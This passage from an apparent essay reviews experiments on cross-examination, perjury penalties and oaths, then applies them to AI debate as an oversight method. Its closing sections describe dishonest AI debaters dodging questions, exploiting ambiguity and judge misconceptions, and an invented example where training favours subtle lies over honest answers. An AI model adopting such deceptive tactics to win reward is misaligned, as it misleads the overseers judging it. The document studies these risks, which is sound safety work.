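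A similar effect may explain a finding from real trials. Evans, Lee and Lyon analysed 46 transcripts of child sexual abuse trials and could predict 83% of the verdicts from how complicated the cross-examination questions were. Juries were more likely to convict when the questions were more complicated. Jurors may have sympathised with the children or been impressed that they stood up to the questioning. Or defence lawyers may have asked more complicated questions when the evidence against their clients was already strong.

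Jurors seem less forgiving when adults change their stories. Mock jurors usually take the change as a sign that the original was untrue, and people judging whether an adult is lying mention consistency more often than any other cue. In Wade and Spearing's first experiment, 66% of the 1,093 answers that people changed had been right the first time, which suggests how far this can mislead jurors. About 83% of the answers that people kept were right, compared with 77% of all first answers. A juror should therefore trust an answer slightly more if it survives such questioning, but shouldn't assume that a changed answer was originally wrong.

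Cross-examination may help more when it concerns a study rather than a memory. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors became better at telling strong scientific evidence from weak when the cross-examination pointed out the flaws in the weak expert's research, partly because it made their deliberations more productive. Some earlier experiments had found no benefit, possibly because their mock jurors never discussed the case. If a lawyer asks an expert about a missing control group, the answer is usually in the published paper, but there's no such record of where an eyewitness was looking.

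### Rough values of *d* and *f*

The next table restates the results in the terms of the invented example of 1,000 witnesses, 700 of them honest. The figures for the Hartwig experiment rest on the assumption that interviewers misjudged liars and truthful suspects at the same rate, since the overall accuracy figures don't separate the two groups. In the last row, *d* is the share of mistaken witnesses whom jurors disbelieved, *f* is the share of accurate witnesses whom they disbelieved, and "honest" means "accurate".

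| Situation | *d* | *f* | Believed witnesses who are honest | Disbelieved witnesses who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching or listening, no evidence (Bond and DePaulo) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 73% | 66% |
| Untrained interviewer with evidence (Hartwig and colleagues) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 75% | 65% |
| Interviewer trained to withhold evidence (Hartwig and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 93% | 29% |
| Cross-examined eyewitnesses, right or mistaken (Wells and colleagues) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 70% | 70% |

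Only the test in the third row should change a juror's mind much. In the last row, jurors are no more likely to believe a witness who is right than one who is wrong.

None of these figures measures *d* in a real trial. The first three rows don't involve courtroom cross-examination, and the last doesn't involve lies. Most of the people in Bond and DePaulo's studies knew that they were looking for lies, and often heard about as many lies as truths. Jurors who expect most witnesses to be honest would probably have lower values of both *d* and *f*. The data support only a rough guess that cross-examination without independent evidence leaves *d* not far above *f*, and that good evidence the witness doesn't expect can separate them widely.

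### How closely the laboratory resembles a trial

The participants in these experiments had little to lose, whereas a victim who withdraws a true accusation may see her attacker go free. Zajac and colleagues concede that experiments can't rule out that the seriousness of a trial protects witnesses from giving up true answers. But trials also frighten people. In studies they review, children questioned in mock courtrooms were more anxious and less accurate than children questioned in less formal settings, and the 75% who changed their testimony in real trials had a great deal at stake.

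High stakes could also make lies harder or easier to detect. Someone who may go to prison will prepare more carefully than a volunteer who has just been asked to lie. He will also be more nervous, but so will many honest witnesses.

Critics also object that students or researchers often do the questioning. This objection applies less to Valentine and Maras, who used a trainee barrister, and not at all to Crossman and colleagues, who used experienced lawyers. The comparison of beginners with experts suggests that skill matters less than lawyers think, at least with mistaken eyewitnesses. It provides little evidence about liars, whose stories a skilled lawyer may be better at discrediting.

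A more serious objection is that the questioners had little evidence to use. Zajac and Hayne's interviewer used the same script to challenge every answer, true or false. A real lawyer can read the witness's earlier statements, visit the scene and concentrate on the weakest point. Without such material, an experiment tests only how well witnesses withstand pressure, and honest people may do no better than liars. Hartwig's results with trained interviewers suggest that this omission could make cross-examination look much worse than it is. The objection is weaker for the many trials in which the lawyer has no useful documents either.

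*Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children* comes closer to real practice. Experienced barristers cross-examined children aged 6 to 11 about a staged theft the children had seen 11 months earlier, using a written defence statement from the mock thief. Because the statement gave only the accused's side, the barristers could learn from it which answers to attack, but not which were false.

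Witnesses in experiments are also usually unprepared, while real lawyers routinely warn theirs about the questions they will face. This difference may make cross-examination look more effective than it is. In a 1981 experiment that Epstein cites, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay gave some eyewitnesses such a warning, and it made the mistaken ones more confident. Jurors tend to believe confident witnesses.

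Finally, most experiments stop when the cross-examination ends, while a real witness can explain her answers on redirect. The recovery in children's accuracy a week later suggests that friendly questions could undo much of the damage. But the person who asked those questions had been with the children at the police station, and the cross-examiner was absent, whereas in court the cross-examiner would be present. Zajac and colleagues also found that lawyers didn't always use redirect, even after a child had withdrawn an accusation. And if witnesses tend to return to their first answers, redirect will restore some false answers as well as true ones. Crossman and colleagues' results suggest that this may happen, since young children's corrections under cross-examination may not have lasted.

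## Experiments on penalties, verification and oaths

The psychologists' experiments varied the method of questioning witnesses. Economists and political scientists have instead paid people to mislead others, then added one courtroom rule at a time, such as a fine for lying or a chance that somebody checks the statement. Because the experimenter knows the truth and sets the fine, these experiments can test whether liars respond to the expected sanction, which can't be tested from court records.

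### A speaker, a listener and a coin

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins asked when it makes sense to believe a stranger. They had voters in mind, but jurors are in much the same position. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) describes the experiments. One person predicts coin tosses she can't see and earns $1 for each correct prediction. An adviser tells her "heads" or "tails" and is free to lie. In some trials he earns money when she is right, and in others when she is wrong. Hidden die rolls can determine which of these applies and whether he knows how the coin fell.

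Suppose the adviser does know, and let *s* be the chance that he gains when she is right. He tells the truth if their interests match and lies if they don't, so his advice is correct with probability *s*, and she should follow it only if *s* is above one half. Now suppose that, with probability *v*, the experimenter checks his advice and replaces any lie with the truth before she hears it. The advice is then correct with probability

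*v* + (1 − *v*) × *s*.

If *s* is 0.3, she should follow the advice once *v* exceeds 29%. If she is certain that the adviser is her opponent, *v* has to exceed 50%. This kind of check protects the listener even if the adviser keeps lying. A penalty works by changing what he says, and he should become honest once it exceeds his gain from lying.

Listeners in the experiments ignored an adviser unless they had reason to think he probably shared their interests, as the model predicted. But people did not always follow their own interests. When Lupia and McCubbins paid people to predict "heads" however the coin had landed, only 86% of the predictions were "heads". Some people get bored, make mistakes or want to see what happens, so small differences between conditions in such experiments mean little.

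### Two experts, one of them an opponent

McCubbins and Cheryl Boudreau later adapted the design to resemble a trial with opposing experts. They gave 324 university students math problems from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each problem had two answer choices and a 60-second time limit. Students gained 50 cents for each right answer, lost 50 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for a blank.

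For each problem, the experimenter picked two students at random as "experts" and showed them the correct answer. Each expert recommended one of the answers to the other students, the listeners. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other expert's payments were the reverse. With the usual 11 listeners, each expert could gain or lose up to $5.50. The listeners knew that one expert was an opponent, but not which one.

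Under some of the extra rules, experts paid a fixed penalty of $1, $5 or $15 for every lie. Under others, a check, applied either always or half the time, replaced any lie with the truth, as in the coin experiments. In some versions, a lie caught by the check also cost the expert $1 or $2. Under the last two rules, the experts could argue with each other in writing, either for free or for $1 a turn.

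A follow-up article, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), splits the listeners by SAT math score. In the table, "weaker" listeners scored 450 to 660 and "stronger" ones 680 to 800. The figures for truth-telling and right answers are changes in percentage points.

| Rule | Expected penalty for a lie | Experts' truth-telling, against no extra rule | Right answers, against working alone | Weaker listeners' earnings per problem | Stronger listeners' earnings per problem |
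|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | none | none | none | 9¢ | 16¢ |
| Two experts, no extra rule | 0 | none | +14 when they disagreed | 7¢ | 19¢ |
| $1 for every lie | $1 | +41 | +51 | 28¢ | 32¢ |
| $5 for every lie | $5 | +45 | +50 | 34¢ | 34¢ |
| $15 for every lie | $15 | +44 | +56 | 35¢ | 36¢ |
| Check half the time | 0 | +5 | +23 | 32¢ | 29¢ |
| Check half the time, $1 if caught | 50¢ | +41 | +46 | 20¢ | 16¢ |
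| Check half the time, $2 if caught | $1 | +35 | +40 | 29¢ | 39¢ |
| Check every time | 0 | +22 | +54 | 26¢ | 32¢ |
| Check every time, $1 if caught | $1 | +46 | +58 | 37¢ | 35¢ |
| Check every time, $2 if caught | $2 | always truthful | +60 | 38¢ | 37¢ |
| Experts exchange reasons, free | 0 | −11 | +44 | 27¢ | 34¢ |
| Experts exchange reasons, $1 a turn | 0 | −5 | +43 | 24¢ | 35¢ |

Competition alone helped less than the article's summary suggests. Listeners who heard two experts gave more right answers than students working alone but did not earn significantly more money, perhaps because they left fewer problems blank and got some of the extra ones wrong. Most of the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth. Listeners were 37 percentage points more likely to be right on those problems than on ones where the experts disagreed. The 14-point gain when the experts disagreed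 was small enough to be due to chance.

### When agreement is a good sign

According to game theory, the listeners should have ignored both experts, because they could not tell the friend from the opponent. Instead they seem to have assumed that two experts who agreed were both right. This worked well, because both experts lied about the same problem only twice.

The rule works because the experts' interests are opposed. The friendly expert loses money by joining a lie, so if the two agree, the opponent is almost certainly telling the truth. The rule gives no protection when everybody who speaks gains from the same lie. In an experiment in *Truth by Consensus* (Camera, Garratt and Monnet, 2024), when people could make money by lying, they routinely misreported an event they had all seen. The paper also shows in theory that consensus can't guarantee the truth even if some of the group have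 to be honest. If Harris and his friend Reed both swear that the light was green, their agreement is weak evidence, because they are on the same side. If Novak's own passenger said it was green, the jury could be fairly confident.

### Small penalties and large ones

Truth-telling barely depended on the size of the penalty. Boudreau and McCubbins report only changes in how often experts told the truth, but their regression implies that a typical expert did so about 53% of the time with no extra rule, 94% with the $1 penalty and 98% with the $15 penalty.

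The $15 penalty was enough because a lie could gain the opponent at most $11. Each of the 11 listeners he turned from the right answer to the wrong one changed his payoff from a 50-cent loss to a 50-cent gain. With a $5 penalty, a lie is profitable only if it turns more than five listeners, and with a $1 penalty, only if it turns more than one.

We can estimate what a lie was worth from the listeners' earnings. They earned about 25 cents more per problem when both experts told the truth than when the experts disagreed. The opponent gains whatever the listeners lose, so with 11 listeners an average lie earned him about $2.75. Under the $1 penalty, he would still have kept $1.75. With a check half the time and a $1 fine, a lie would reach the listeners only half the time, so it would be worth about $1.38, against an expected fine of 50 cents. If he cared only about money, he should have lied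 in both conditions, but a typical expert told the truth about 94% of the time in each.

The experts therefore didn't behave quite as the penalty formula predicts. Expected sanctions of $5 and $15 deterred lying, as it predicts, but so did sanctions too small to make lying unprofitable. Some experts may have guessed that few listeners would believe them. Announcing a penalty "for lying" may also have reminded them that lying is wrong, in a game whose rules otherwise allowed it. Boudreau and McCubbins's design can't separate these explanations.

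Many people also expect to be disbelieved when they lie. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive*, had people record true and false video messages about news events. The speakers wrongly thought their true messages would be more believable. Most told the truth when their task was to persuade somebody, even though they were paid to lie, but most lied when they didn't have to persuade anybody. In the terms used earlier for Harris, these speakers overestimated *d*, the chance of exposure, and the mistake made them more honest.

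### Certainty against severity

Criminologists have long argued that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. The experts' behaviour gives little support to either side. With a $1 fine, truth-telling rose by 41 points when checks happened half the time and by 46 when they were certain. With a $2 fine and checks half the time, it rose by 35. Both differences are well within the margin of error, which for most of these estimates is 25 points or more in each direction. The experiments also detected no difference between a $1 penalty and a $15 one, but the results are too imprecise to show that the two work equally well. About 94% of experts were already honest at $1, which left little room for improvement.

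The clear difference in truth-telling was between having some penalty and having none. A check that only corrected the lie did not significantly increase truth-telling, whether it happened half the time or always. When a lie was certain to be corrected, an expert neither gained nor lost by telling it, and some apparently lied anyway. Adding a fine to the check made most of them stop.

More frequent checks helped the listeners. Without any fine, right answers rose by 23 points when the experimenter checked half the time and by 54 points when he checked every time. Most of this improvement came from listeners hearing corrected statements, not from experts becoming more honest. Courts have no comparable device, because a cross-examiner who exposes a lie shows the jury that the witness is unreliable but not what really happened.

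### Weaker listeners and harder problems

A listener who attempts every problem and earns an average of 35 cents per problem is right 85% of the time, and one who earns 9 cents is right 59% of the time. With two experts and no extra rule, weaker listeners did no better than weaker students working alone, while stronger listeners earned 12 cents more per problem than weaker ones. Listeners who could partly solve the problem themselves could tell which expert was lying.

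Penalties mostly removed this gap. A weaker listener who knows that lying costs the experts $15 can believe them. Boudreau and McCubbins use this result to answer people who think ordinary jurors can't handle complex trials. However, the weaker group's scores ran up to the 87th percentile nationally, so many of its members were good at mathematics. Gaps of 10 or 11 cents also remained under two of the rules, and they count as closed only because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

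The difficulty of the problems was a bigger obstacle than lack of skill. Boudreau and McCubbins called a problem hard if fewer than half of the students working alone solved it.

| Rule | Earnings on easy problems | Earnings on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29¢ | 2¢ |
| Two experts, no extra rule | 25¢ | 13¢ |
| $1 for every lie | 44¢ | 36¢ |
| $15 for every lie | 53¢ | 40¢ |
| Check half the time | 50¢ | −9¢ |
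| Check every time | 45¢ | 38¢ |
| Experts exchange reasons, free | 45¢ | 12¢ |

One figure exceeds the 50 cents that anyone could earn because the figures are regression estimates. Listeners lost money on hard problems when the experimenter checked half the time and fined nobody. The experts had little reason to be honest, and half of their lies got through. On some hard problems, as few as 6% of the students working alone were right, so the wrong answer was probably tempting and a lie supporting it easy to believe. The negative figure may also be partly noise, since a 50% chance of a check produced 43 cents with a $1 fine but only 14 cents with a $2 fine.

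Of these experiments, the ones in which experts exchanged reasons come closest to the argument in a trial. After seeing the correct answer, the experts took turns defending their recommendations, up to three times each, with reasons they wrote themselves or picked from a list of good and bad ones. The listeners then read a transcript. The opponent always lied and the friendly expert never did, so listeners always saw two contradictory recommendations. Their share of right answers was still 44 percentage points higher than that of students working alone, almost as large a gain as under a penalty. Charging the experts $1 a turn made no significant difference.

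But the reasons helped mainly on easy problems. On hard ones, listeners who read them earned 12 cents, about the same as listeners who heard only the recommendations and about a third of what listeners earned when a penalty was certain. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that most listeners couldn't follow the reasons, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. Unlike reasons, a penalty helps even listeners who understand nothing about the problem.

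### An opponent or a judge asking the questions

Boudreau and McCubbins concluded that reformers should strengthen adversarial trials instead of replacing them with a system led by judges. None of their experiments had a judge who asked questions, so they could not compare the two systems.

In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek compared questioning controlled by the parties with questioning controlled by a judge. Participants tried to bring out a hidden fact that would damage one side. The judge's questions brought it out more often when one side knew the fact and the other had no idea of it, but the parties' questions did better when the other side had a hint.

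This fits the experiments on holding evidence back. Novak saw the light himself, so his lawyer knows which answer to attack. The doctor's lawyer in the malpractice example may not know whether an old record exists, and then has no obvious advantage over a judge. The finding also somewhat supports the German practice of letting judges lead, at least in cases where one side holds all the information.

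A court still has to decide the case when the fact stays hidden. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, used their data to examine those cases separately. They were testing the economist Hyun Song Shin's prediction that the two procedures would differ systematically in how they respond to a failure of proof. All these comparisons began with an existing dispute, so they can't show which procedure would lead to fewer disputes or more settlements.

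### An oath with nothing behind it

Nicolas Jacquemet, Stéphane Luchini, Julie Rosaz and Jason Shogren found in *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019) that people who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth lied less than people who had not. There was no penalty for breaking the oath, so it added nothing to the expected sanction, *p* × *S*, and would have made no difference if people responded only to that sanction.

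A much larger experiment by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues, published in 2024, suggests that an oath's wording matters. More than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they could make money by under-reporting their income for tax. Some first accepted one of 21 short honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths increased honest reporting by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect.

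Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. The best-known field study reported that an insurance company's customers were more honest about their mileage when they signed a declaration at the top of the form instead of the bottom. The journal retracted the article in 2021 after other researchers showed that the insurance data were fabricated. A large attempt to repeat the article's laboratory results had already failed.

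The oath may also affect listeners. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, listeners trusted experts more when the experts faced a penalty. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) tested whether a claim becomes more persuasive when people learn that it was made in testimony to a court or to Congress. In many experiments, including several national surveys, it rarely did. One difference is that Boudreau and McCubbins explained the penalties to their listeners and paid them for correct answers to a quiz about the rules, whereas Nyhan's participants learned only that a statement was testimony and had to work out for themselves whether that gave the speaker a reason to be honest. Jurors are somewhere in between, since they see the witness swear but seldom learn how rarely anyone goes to prison for perjury.

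### What the games leave out

In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments, an expert who told the truth never paid a penalty, because the experts knew the correct answer and the experimenter's checks were never wrong. In the terms used for trials, *f* was zero and there could be no chilling effect. The success of the $15 penalty therefore does not show how many honest witnesses a similar penalty would deter from testifying.

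The lies were also simple. An expert only had to write "a" instead of "b". He had no story to keep consistent, and nobody questioned him about details. This is closer to Harris's single false word than to Reed's invented afternoon, but Harris has to defend his word under questioning. Only the exchange of reasons tested anything like that, and the experts there had time to think and wrote their answers anonymously.

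Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Students may give up a lie worth $2.75 because lying feels unpleasant, but still lie for $50,000 or to defend a brother. But the rules told them that lying was allowed, and their victims lost only 50 cents, so they had less reason to feel guilty than a witness who helps send an innocent man to prison. The $1 penalty is less trivial than it sounds, since it was more than a third of what a typical lie earned. For a lie worth $50,000, that is equivalent to fining every liar about $18,000.

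Boudreau and McCubbins drew new experts for each problem to stop them from building reputations, because a juror normally hears a witness only once. But police officers, informants and professional experts testify repeatedly and learn what happens to people who lie. A one-off game can't show whether they become more careful or less careful, as Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's speakers did if somebody corrected their mistake.

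The biggest gap in this research is the effect of a very small chance of punishment. The lowest chance of a fine in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments was one half, while Harris's invented example assumed one in a thousand, and the true figure for perjury may be lower still. A $1 fine on one lie in a thousand would have an expected cost of a tenth of a cent, and nobody knows whether it would still make 94% of experts honest. Researchers could test a $1,000 fine on one lie in a thousand, which has the same expected cost as a $1 fine on every lie, but few universities would let them collect $1,000 from a student.

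## What the courtroom record implies for judges of AI debate

Boudreau and McCubbins could fine every lie in their games because they knew the right answers. Companies that build AI systems also control the rewards. They train a system partly by reinforcement learning, in which it tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that score well. But on a hard question, the trainers may not know which response deserves a high score. If they score each response by how convincing it looks, they will reward convincing mistakes.

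In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed letting two AI systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge who may know much less than either of them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be false, and the judge can question it.

### The rules of the game

In an AI debate, two systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. Debates are used only for training, and afterward people can ask the system for an answer directly.

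In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two AI systems debate where to go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument instead of hearing everything relevant to both places. If the first system switches to Hawaii halfway through, it should lose, because it has admitted that Alaska was not the best answer.

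The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting. They do prove that when both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

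Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose a debater claims there are 173 and has to divide them between the lower and upper halves of the range. It says 97 and 76. Its opponent knows that the upper half contains only 75, so it challenges that half, and the debater must divide it again. The two counts must add up to the false total each time, so at least one is always wrong, and the opponent always knows which. After ten divisions only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty divisions.

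Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two systems competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose pixels but not alter them, much as the parties in Fluet and Lanzi's model can withhold evidence but not forge it. Irving and colleagues consider this essential, because nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown. Likewise, without a recording of Harris's traffic light, two AI systems arguing about its colour would leave the judge no better informed than Novak's jury.

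### What replaces the perjury charge

| At a trial | In AI debate |
|---|---|
| Opposing witnesses and their lawyers | Two AI systems, each acting as both witness and lawyer |
| Jury | A human or AI judge |
| Oath | An instruction to be honest, if the trainers give one |
| Losing the case and one's credibility | A lower training reward |
| A later perjury charge | Nothing |

A debater's reward falls whenever the judge decides against it. Nobody has to discover the lie later, decide that it is worth prosecuting, or prove what the debater believed. A false answer lowers the debater's reward by the same amount whether it was a lie or a mistake, as under the penalty for wrong testimony that Cooter and Emons proposed.

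This makes the condition for honesty much simpler than the one for Harris. Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A lie earns 1 − *d* on average and a true answer earns 1 − *f*, so telling the truth pays better whenever

*d* > *f*.

When one AI debater must defend the truth and the other a falsehood, the punishment rate and the size of the penalty no longer matter. Whenever the judge believes the lie, the honest debater loses, so honesty is the better strategy as long as the judge is right more than half the time.

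By design, a debater loses reward when its lie is exposed, which is an advantage over a trial. But the penalty is for failing to convince the judge, so a true answer that the judge finds implausible is penalised as much as an exposed lie. Unlike a nervous witness, who can stay at home, a debater has to take part, but it can learn to drop a true answer for one that is easier to believe.

### Checking quotations and questioning copies

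Debaters can quote from a document that is too long for the judge to read. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) used questions about short stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Software can compare each quotation with the text, whereas no court can check a witness's memory this way. If the judge sees the result, inventing a quotation becomes pointless. A debater can still quote a true sentence misleadingly, roughly as Bronston did with his answer about the Swiss account, so an opponent who has read the whole story still has to supply the context.

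In 2019 and 2020, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate by having human experts argue over short physics puzzles in front of judges who found the puzzles confusing. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In unstructured debates, even clever judges who spent about an hour were unreliable. The dishonest expert dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the discussion.

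When the researchers made the experts focus on one claim at a time, the dishonest side exploited ambiguity instead. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to ten, when there are four. It says three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges the first count, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent challenges the second, it lists 5 and 7. It can defend each count separately, but it has counted 5 twice.

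Barnes and Christiano solved this by letting the opponent question an earlier copy of the debater that doesn't know which claim the opponent will attack. The opponent asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the second claim is false. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the total doesn't follow. If different copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. With perfect players, this rule extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which probably contains harder problems.

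A judge keeps Harris out of the courtroom during other testimony for a similar reason, but copying a debater works better, because the copy knows everything the debater knew and nobody can tell it what has happened since. Suppose a debater hasn't decided what "between" means, and each of ten copies picks one of two meanings at random. All ten will agree only once in 512 times. But if each copy of an honest debater gives an odd answer 2% of the time, at least one of the ten will do so in 18% of cases, so a judge who treated any disagreement as a lie would disbelieve many honest debaters. A judge who waited until at least three of the ten copies disagreed with the rest would catch 89% of the undecided debaters and wrongly suspect about one honest debater in a thousand. These figures are invented, and they assume that the copies err independently.

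A dishonest AI debater also benefits from not getting tired. Sanchirico expects long questioning to wear down a human liar, but an AI debater can have the whole transcript in front of it, and its hundredth answer needn't be any worse than its first. Questioning copies of a debater exposes one that changes its story to suit the question, but doesn't directly expose one that has settled on a single false story, because every copy will tell it. The opponent then has to know where the story is weakest and attack it there.

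All this still rests mostly on argument rather than experiment. Barnes and Christiano's group found the rule promising in several worked examples, but they had not tested one of their two versions for human debaters. They also feared that training under the rule might never stabilize, because a debater would need to be predictable to some copies of itself and unpredictable to others. None of the AI experiments described below lets a debater question copies of its opponent.

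### What judges gain from hearing a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise the early experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues showed debaters a text but hid it from the judge, and found that debate worked better than consultancy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that debate was effective in Michael's study with strong human debaters but not with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

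In 2024 Khan and colleagues also hid the text and used language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and the judges did even better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In another 2024 study, which Kenton also led, the judge could see everything the debaters saw in some tasks, including mathematics and coding. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. These results suggest that much of the early benefit came from debaters giving the judge facts. That fits the courtroom experiments in which questioners did best when they had evidence.

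Some of debate's advantage over consultancy also came from gullible judges. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one earlier study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If it believed true and false arguments equally often, *d* and *f* were both 0.1 and its verdicts contained no information. Arnesen's group therefore trained a calibrated judge, one whose confidence matches how often it is right. According to Michael, debate was still the only procedure in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

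Two newer experiments measured what people believed before and after hearing the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They had about half their judges start with a true general belief about the subject and the other half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person judged one debate.

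| Judges | Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
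| GPT-5.2, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology (Carro and colleagues) | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

In both experiments debate improved people's judgments and consultancy did not. But people still sided with the false answer after 30% of the debates about COVID-19 and 42% of those about science. The percentages in the second experiment are consistent with 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate. If so, coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in eleven. The debate clearly helped people who had started out mostly wrong, but it may not have made them much better than chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit extended to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but by their own test that rise could easily be luck.

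Debate helped one of the AI judges in the table and may have hurt the other, Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall in its accuracy was slightly too small to rule out chance. In most of the other settings that Carro and colleagues tried, AI judges showed no improvement comparable to the human judges'. Among panels of judges, a weighted vote raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel method significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy. When identical AI judges deliberated, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

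### Checking a critic's claim instead of trusting it

Even if a judge is right more than half the time on average, a debater may still do better by lying on some questions. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on three-quarters of questions and 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because of a common misconception. The judge is right 70% of the time overall, about as often as the people in the COVID-19 debates. Training would still reward lying on the questions the judge usually gets wrong, if the debater could tell which ones they were. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues, who show in theory that a judge's systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win.

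*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how judges use an opponent's criticism. One model solved a problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the consultancy used for comparison, the solver defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

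Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In those pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions in debate than in consultancy and rejected about as many right ones. A wrong solution may be a mistake rather than a lie, but better cross-examination should produce this pattern, with *d* rising and *f* staying about the same.

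In the other two pairings, debate made no difference. The critics there were no better than their judges at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges checked less for themselves once they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, one judge worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. Griffin makes a similar complaint about courts that rely on cross-examination. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

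No study here isolates questioning by an opponent, but a few results come close. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, leaving only the solution and the first critique, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions between rounds made no significant difference, and they report that Khan and colleagues found the same. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy, people could question the consultant but did no better as a result. In these tests, the judges asking questions knew less than the system they were questioning, like the doctor's lawyer who doesn't know whether an old medical record exists. We can infer little from these findings about questions from an opponent who knows where the weak point is.

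Some evidence suggests that honesty helps a debater. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models did better when they argued for positions they had chosen themselves. This is encouraging for Irving and colleagues' central claim, but the experiment did not measure whether judges reached the right answer, and a model can sincerely choose a wrong position.

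### Debaters that learn from the verdicts

Most of these experiments used debaters that did not learn from the verdicts. A debater in training is like the narcotics officer who has testified fifty times, but it may take part in thousands of debates, and every verdict changes its behaviour. As the debater adapts, the judge can get worse at catching its lies even if the judge does not change.

In an invented example, a system starts out giving 50% honest answers, 45% crude lies, and 5% subtle lies. The judge believes honest answers 70% of the time, catches crude lies 90% of the time, and catches subtle lies 20% of the time. After each round of training, each kind of answer's new share is proportional to its old share multiplied by how often the judge believed it.

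| Rounds of training | Honest answers | Crude lies | Subtle lies | Lies the judge catches (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 83% |
| 2 | 87% | 2% | 11% | 29% |
| 10 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 20% |
| 20 | 41% | 0% | 59% | 20% |

At first training looks like a success, because it removes the crude lies. Then subtle lies, which win 80% of the time, gradually displace honest answers, which win 70%. The judge began with *d* well above *f*, so lies won less often than honest answers on average, but over a long training run honest answers have to win more often than the most successful kind of lie. If the judge believed honest answers 85% of the time, the subtle lies would disappear too. Sanchirico pointed out that human offenders avoid detection in a similar way. Each offender has to work out how, whereas reinforcement learning finds the successful methods without anyone intending it.

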